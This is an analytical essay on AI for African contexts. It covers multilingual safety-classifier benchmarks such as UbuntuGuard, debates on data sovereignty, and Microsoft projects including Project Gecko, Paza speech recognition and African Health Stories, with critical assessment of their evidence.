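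Even when developers test several languages, the way they combine the results affects who is protected. Yong and colleagues reanalysed older harmlessness scores, out of 100, for ten languages. ChatGPT had a better average than Google's PaLM-2, 85.6 against 82.2, but a lower score in its worst language, 62.6 against 70.1. The open model Vicuna averaged 69.3 but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. These models are long out of date, but developers still have to choose whether to aim for a high average or a minimum score in every language, and speakers of smaller languages are most at risk if they aim for the average.

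In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested guardian models in African languages. These models check another AI system's conversations for harmful content. Some apply a fixed list of rules, while others apply rules the user supplies, so a Kenyan hospital could in principle write its own. Abdullahi and colleagues hope this will give regions some sovereignty over what counts as acceptable.

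Their test began with a Google project in which 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote difficult questions for AI. One was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm. For each question they selected, the researchers had GPT-5 write five to eight rules for a suitable reply. Two other models then wrote a conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The researchers put the rules and conversations into African languages with Google Translate. After they removed poor translations, 2,307 test cases in ten languages remained.

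They tested eight guardians and seven general-purpose open models on whether they could tell the two kinds of conversation apart. These are some of the F1 scores, here out of 100:

| Model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general) | 98.42 | 83.14 | 80.59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (general) | 98.51 | 87.62 | 76.50 |
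| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B (guardian, supplied rules) | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B (guardian, supplied rules) | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 |
| CultureGuard (guardian, fixed rules) | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 |
| NeMoGuard (guardian, fixed rules) | 36.94 | 1.77 | 1.41 |

When everything was in an African language, DeepSeek had the best result, 80.59, almost 18 points below its English score. In this setting, the models misjudged 24% of cases in Swahili but 44% in Nyanja, which is spoken in Malawi. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that larger models perform better. This was true of the Llama and Qwen models, but the larger gpt-oss models did worse than the smaller ones. The researchers did not test the strongest commercial models.

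The drop is evidence of a language problem more than a cultural one, because the best models handled English cases about the same sort of African situations almost perfectly. Some of the drop may also come from bad translation, since only four native speakers checked samples, 20 each, and nobody checked six of the ten languages. The test also didn't establish whether AI can follow rules that Africans have chosen, because although African experts wrote the questions, the rules were written by an American company's model.

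In July 2026, GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* added 4,216 reproducible tests of unsafe behaviour in African languages and settings.

Local rules would also raise the question of who in each country writes them. Uganda passed a law in 2023 that punishes the "promotion of homosexuality", and a ministry there could tell a guardian to block health advice for gay people. Moving decisions from California to Kampala gives Uganda more control, but it may leave some Ugandans less safe. The white paper's contributors partly recognise this danger, since their worst-case future includes illegitimate surveillance by despotic governments.

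### Microsoft's interest

O'Neill's case for equity also helps Microsoft's sales in Africa. According to her profile, she has presented her research to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates. This access gives her influence that an outside critic would lack, but also a reason to avoid conclusions that would hurt the company.

The best reply is that O'Neill has put her name to several such conclusions. The white paper *AI and the Future of Work in Africa* warns against dependence on firms from the Global North, criticises the unpaid use of online data and suggests separate African models. In the keynote, O'Neill said that no one company "can or should" do this work alone. The white paper's contributors also included sceptics. In an article by the development agency NEPAD, the technology entrepreneur Joseph Berkoh recalled wondering, when he joined, how open multinational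 companies were to involving indigenous stakeholders. He came to admire the paper as an example of "Africans curating their own narratives".

This answers the charge that the paper is marketing but does not commit Microsoft to anything. The proposals that could cost the company most, such as paying for data, are also among the vaguest. A published contract with an African community that set out payment and the right to withdraw would be stronger evidence than another recommendation.

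### Are "African" and "Western" useful categories?

The white paper describes Africa as "not a monolith", with 54 countries at different stages of development, but it also refers to the continent's "community-centric ethos". It praises African entrepreneurship and describes professionals who run side businesses, which does not fit a simple contrast with Western individualism. "Western" is an equally loose label, since works councils, which the paper recommends for African workplaces, are well established in Germany.

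Most of the practical recommendations hold despite this objection. The case for creating jobs depends on how many young people need work, and the case for paying contributors would apply equally in Norway. The proposals about communal decisions depend more on the contrast between cultures, so they need evidence from the communities concerned.

"Global South", which O'Neill uses in the keynote, has drawn similar criticism. Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners of AI ethics. They concluded that the term lumps together very different countries and implies that these countries lag in AI and its regulation, that their people do not understand technology, and that technology only flows outwards from rich countries. Many interviewees felt pressure to use it anyway because of how research and funding work. All the interviewees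 spoke English and six worked in the United States, so the sample has some of the bias that the paper describes.

Radiya-Dixit and Christin recommend naming specific regions and communities. O'Neill's laboratory usually does this in its research, studying businesses in Kenya and Nigeria or young people in Nairobi. Her broader claims are harder to defend, because findings from Kenya and Nigeria, which have large technology sectors, may not apply in Chad.

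### What a recording leaves out

Some critics question the demand for more data. CASTAC's *Automating Language, Losing Relationality*, a blog post by a South African computational linguist and a linguistic anthropologist, begins with a grandmother who pauses before answering a child. Her meaning depends on her tone, the silence and their shared history, none of which enters a text dataset. The writers also dislike the label "low-resource", because it echoes a colonial picture of Africa as a blank space for outsiders to fill.

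Their most concrete example is Sesotho, a language of Lesotho and South Africa in which a syllable's pitch can change a word's meaning or grammar. Its standard spelling does not mark pitch, so that information is missing from the written Sesotho used to train a model. Written English also leaves out tone of voice, but this removes less of the words' basic meaning.

Speech recordings would solve part of this problem, and the white paper already recommends collecting them, partly because the work could create jobs. A recording keeps the grandmother's pitch and pause, but not what the child knows about her. CASTAC's writers therefore want native speakers to annotate cultural meaning as well as grammar, and they suggest that leaving a dataset incomplete can be an ethical choice. Data sovereignty would then have to include a community's right to keep some of its knowledge out of AI, even if the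 models served its members less well.

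## What design practices does O'Neill propose, and how well do they work?

Communities have little influence over an AI system unless its developers involve them early. In her 2024 keynote, O'Neill called for AI that is "globally equitable by design", and asked for diverse settings, diverse datasets and closer work between disciplines. She described the fieldwork side of her approach to ACM ByteCast. Together with her laboratory's projects, these sources suggest a method with five steps:

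1. Researchers follow people around at work before anyone decides what to build.
2. They choose the problem with the people who have it. O'Neill complains that designers too often start with a technology and then look for a use for it.
3. Social scientists, designers and machine-learning engineers work as one team. O'Neill set up the Nairobi laboratory with this mixture on purpose.
4. The team gathers speech, text or video from the places where people will use the system.
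5. Those people test it there, on ordinary phones, and their complaints shape the next version.

Designers have long worked this way on the parts of software that people see. O'Neill wants to extend the practice to the models underneath, including the choice of training data.

### What fieldwork found in Kenyan businesses

An early example is *It's only when somebody says a tool worked for them* (Awori, Allela and colleagues, 2022), which examined how 40 small and medium-sized Kenyan businesses took up digital tools during the pandemic. O'Neill was the last of the five authors. According to Microsoft's *Digital Transformation of SMBs in Africa*, the research ran from April to June 2021 and included Microsoft customers and non-customers, and both physical and office workers.

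The firms mostly adopted tools in reaction to events, and a recommendation from someone who had used a tool counted for a lot. Awori and colleagues found that social ties also affected how businesses started, grew and survived. They called this view of a business "socio-tecture". A follow-up paper, *Social by Nature* (Ankrah, Awori, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), describes its main elements as social networks, business practices built on relationships, and employees who produce knowledge.

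If owners rely on each other, developers may do better to let one owner show another what a tool did for her than to assume that each compares prices and features on her own. Ankrah and colleagues propose starting from the strengths of African firms when designing generative AI for them.

Some firms fitted the pattern less well than others. Microsoft found that the businesses that pushed their partners to go digital belonged to larger groups with their own IT departments and behaved more like big companies. The study also covered only one country, in an unusual year. Small firms in many countries rely on word of mouth, so the study cannot show how specific the pattern is to Kenya.

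### Project Gecko

Project Gecko is the laboratory's most complete attempt to apply the method. Microsoft researchers in Nairobi, India and the United States run it with Digital Green, a development organisation that began as a Microsoft Research India project. O'Neill's laboratory is one of three co-leads, and Microsoft Research's *Advancing AI to meet needs of the global majority*, from November 2025, lists her among 25 researchers who played an integral role in the project.

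The team started with small farms in Kenya and India, where farmers often depend on extension agents for agricultural advice. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024) explain that these agents struggle to give timely, specific advice in remote areas, where soil, climate and crop varieties differ greatly. O'Neill was not an author of that paper. Singh and most of the co-authors worked for Digital Green, which had already built an AI assistant called FarmerChat.

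Fieldwork influenced what Gecko added. Farmers preferred to speak, and in their own languages, and the word for the same thing could change from one district to the next. Much farming knowledge was in conversation and video, including Digital Green's library of more than 10,000 videos in over 40 languages and dialects, so the researchers built a prototype of FarmerChat that answers from those videos.

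A farmer in Nyeri County can ask it a question aloud in Kikuyu. Software called MMCTAgent breaks the question into parts, searches the videos' sound, images and transcripts, and puts together an answer, which a built-in "critic" checks. The farmer gets a spoken answer in Kikuyu, a written one in English, and a video that starts at the relevant moment, which might be 3 minutes and 50 seconds into a half-hour recording.

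More than 130 farmers in the two countries took part in studies of the tool. The team then changed it to ask clarifying questions, give more practical answers and suggest follow-ups. The team also added ways for farmers to share advice, which fits the socio-tecture study's findings about trust.

Microsoft Research reports better answers, usability and trust than with more generic models, but it gives no figures, so the improvement could be large or barely noticeable. A farmer in Bihar, India, told the company that she was seeing better results in her fields, but this is a single testimonial chosen by Microsoft.

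In a larger study of similar services, the research firm 60 Decibels surveyed over 800 small farmers, 38% of them women, who had used AI advice services in Kenya and Bihar. Gates Foundation, GIZ and CLEAR Global's *Building AI based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2025) calls the evidence "first promising". Five groups of organisations had built prototypes under that programme, so the survey does not isolate the effect of Gecko's video search. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes further user testing of FarmerChat in Kenya and India, planned for 2025 to 2027.

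For education, researchers in India used VeLLM, the platform Gecko is built on, to develop Shiksha copilot, which helps teachers draft lesson plans. Microsoft Research says the copilot saves teachers time and improves educational outcomes in rural India, but again gives no figures.

Gecko's researchers have also written three "playbooks" for other developers. According to Microsoft Research's *Project Gecko*, Paza covers speech recognition, Vibhasha covers language-model applications for multilingual settings, and Atlas covers the design and testing of AI across cultures. The playbooks could spread the method more widely than any single farming tool if other teams use them, but the project page gives no example of a team that has.

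### Paza

The farmers preferred to use speech, which was a weakness in Gecko because existing speech models often failed to recognise their languages or accents. The laboratory responded with Paza, named after a Swahili phrase for raising one's voice. It includes speech recognition models for Swahili, Dholuo (the Luo language), Kalenjin, Kikuyu, Maasai and Somali, and a public benchmark called PazaBench.

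O'Neill contributed to Paza mainly as laboratory director. CIO Africa's *Microsoft launches Paza to advance speech recognition for low resource languages* names the engineer Mercy Muchai as one of the project leads. Microsoft Research's *Paza* launch post lists O'Neill among 17 credited researchers, but she did not co-write either of the main technical papers.

The team fine-tuned three models: Microsoft's Phi-4, Meta's MMS and OpenAI's Whisper. Muchai, Chege and colleagues (2026) compared the same three under controlled conditions in *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages*. Their main measure was character error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added characters divided by the number of characters in the correct transcript. A rate of 0.20 means about one error for every five characters.

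These are the rates for two of the models after training on about 450 hours of speech per language:

| Language | MMS | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Dholuo | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Swahili | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Kalenjin | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Somali | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Maasai | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The researchers trained Phi-4 on all six languages together here. When they trained it on 200 hours of Kikuyu alone, its error rate in Kikuyu was only 0.21. Whisper's error rate under the same conditions was 0.71, partly because it tends to add text that isn't in the audio or repeat text.

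Increasing the amount of speech from 150 to 450 hours did not always help much. MMS improved by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. Phi-4 improved by 4.4 points on average, but it got worse at Swahili, and with only six languages the overall change was not statistically significant.

The kind of speech made a bigger difference. The researchers trained each model on 200 hours of general Kikuyu, then added 38 hours of Kikuyu speech about farming. On recordings from the same farming collection, Phi-4's error rate fell by up to 83%, and MMS's fell from 0.33 to 0.21. On farming speech from a separate source, Whisper's error rate fell by up to 70%, but MMS's rose from 0.32 to 0.56. MMS had apparently learned the peculiarities of the first collection, and a test on that collection alone would not have revealed this.

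This is good evidence for gathering local data and for testing a model somewhere new. It is weaker evidence about use in a field, since the separate test consisted of people reading aloud. Microsoft Research did test early Kikuyu and Swahili models on phones with farmers, who pointed out the most disruptive mistakes. Their feedback is useful because character error rate treats all characters alike, but getting a pesticide's name wrong matters more to a farmer than misspelling a greeting. The launch post acknowledges community evaluators in Nyeri and Nandi but gives neither the number of farmers nor an error rate from these trials.

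PazaBench began in 2026 with 39 African languages and 51 models, though some Microsoft pages give 52. The Microsoft Research's *PazaBench Leaderboard* page now lists 61 languages and 53 models. Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026), in *PazaBench*, tested 52 models on 199,438 recordings in the original 39 languages. These are some of the median scores, with word error rate calculated like character error rate but for whole words:

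| Model | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's largest Omnilingual model | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Meta's MMS, before Paza's fine-tuning | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Paza's version of Phi-4 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Phi-4, before Paza's fine-tuning | 0.85 | 1.23 |

Word error rate can exceed 1 because a model can add words that nobody spoke. Meta's broad models lead by a wide margin, but the comparison puts Paza at a disadvantage because its version of Phi-4 was trained on only six of the 39 languages. According to Microsoft Research's *Paza* product page, the Paza models outperform earlier leading systems in those six.

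Even the best model in the table made about one error for every three words. The benchmark also leaves out code-mixing and background noise, which Gecko's fieldwork identified as a problem. Microsoft does not recommend using Paza's version of Phi-4 in the real world without further testing, according to the model card reproduced by FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models.

### African Health Stories

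African Health Stories applies the same approach to advice for people with type 2 diabetes. O'Neill presented the plan in her keynote as an example of the collaboration she wants. She spoke for the team but did not describe her own role. The team includes public health researchers from Stellenbosch University, human-computer interaction specialists from Swansea University, and machine-learning and data scientists from the University of Pretoria.

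According to Microsoft's *African Health Stories*, 12.7% of South Africans aged 20 to 79 had a diabetes diagnosis in 2019. Changes in diet and exercise can help, but the usual advice is generic and clinic visits are short. The team is therefore building a tool that turns advice into stories. Patients and health workers can generate the stories as text, speech or images and then adapt them. For example, someone who cannot afford the foods on a standard diet sheet might ask for a story about a character who shops where she does.

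Because a convincing story could still contain bad medical advice, medical experts are helping to develop automated checkers and verify that they are accurate. The team planned to test stories about diet and exercise with 300 people in the Western Cape, but Microsoft's project page reports no results. Ray described what the tool was meant to do in April 2026 but gave no results either. The project is a good example of O'Neill's mixed teams, but it doesn't yet show that they produce better health advice.

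### Do these projects contradict the keynote?

In her keynote, O'Neill said that fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) were unlikely to work well unless developers "design and build for these diverse contexts from the beginning". Her laboratory then fine-tuned existing models for Paza and used a form of retrieval for FarmerChat. Microsoft Research wrote in 2025 that the Gecko team had begun building speech models "from scratch", but the Paza models it released are adaptations of existing ones.

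Whether this is a contradiction depends on what O'Neill meant developers have to design from the beginning. If she meant the underlying model, Paza is partly evidence against her. Phi-4 officially supported speech in eight languages, none of which were among Paza's six. Yet when Muchai and colleagues trained each model on 200 hours of a single language, Phi-4 had the lowest character error rate in four of the six, beating MMS, which had started with 1,162 languages.

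Early language coverage still helped with transcription. Meta's Omnilingual models, which cover more than 1,600 languages, lead PazaBench. MMS did not support Maasai but supported Samburu, a closely related language. Starting from the Samburu component for Maasai, and from a related language's component for Kalenjin, reduced character errors by 6% to 20% compared with starting from scratch. Transcription is easier than O'Neill's knowledge problem, because a model can correctly transcribe the name of a crop disease without containing any information on how to treat it.

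If she meant the whole product, Gecko applies her claim. The team studied farmers first, then used fine-tuning and retrieval to meet the needs it found. The retrieval relied on local videos that Digital Green had spent nearly two decades collecting, so a developer without such a library would have little to retrieve. This reading also fits O'Neill's 2025 comment on Gecko, in which she called for "new methods for fine-tuning" and did not reject the technique.

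The second reading is more plausible but makes the claim weaker, because a company could then start from a general American model if it involved Kenyan farmers in designing the product. A proper test would give two teams the same model and budget and have only one of them do fieldwork. The farming-speech experiment comes closest, but it tested the value of local data, not the value of the fieldwork that might lead a team to collect it.

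### Cost, upkeep and ownership

None of the three projects has yet shown a lasting benefit, such as higher farm incomes or better control of diabetes. Farmers who trust a tool's answers may still lose their crops. Measuring the tool's effect on farmers would take at least a few seasons and a comparison with farmers who did not have it.

The cost is also unclear. Microsoft Research calls Gecko's approach cost-effective but gives no cost per farmer. For Paza, training Phi-4 on all six languages took 53 hours on four high-end Nvidia chips, which is modest for AI development. Collecting speech probably costs more. Gecko's researchers drew on 3,000 hours of recordings from Kenyan partners, and many smaller languages have nothing comparable.

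Somebody also has to maintain these tools as pests, medical advice and the underlying models change. Digital Green can update its own videos and app, but the video search depends on software from Microsoft's researchers, and the future of the engineering centre that houses the Nairobi laboratory is uncertain.

Ownership of these tools is divided. Digital Green runs FarmerChat, while Microsoft has released MMCTAgent's code and the Paza models for others to use. Paza's version of Phi-4 was trained on public recordings and a proprietary Kikuyu dataset. Open release lets a Kenyan start-up build on the results, but it does not in itself pay the people who recorded their voices or give them any control.

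Microsoft also supports other organisations in building their own models. Ray reports that its AI for Good Lab is working with the Masakhane African Languages Hub and the Gates Foundation on LINGUA Africa, which offers $5.5 million in grants for African language models in education, food security, health and government services. The funders choose the projects, but an African organisation that wins a grant can decide how to build its model and keep the expertise it gains. It would need other funding to run the model after the grant ends.
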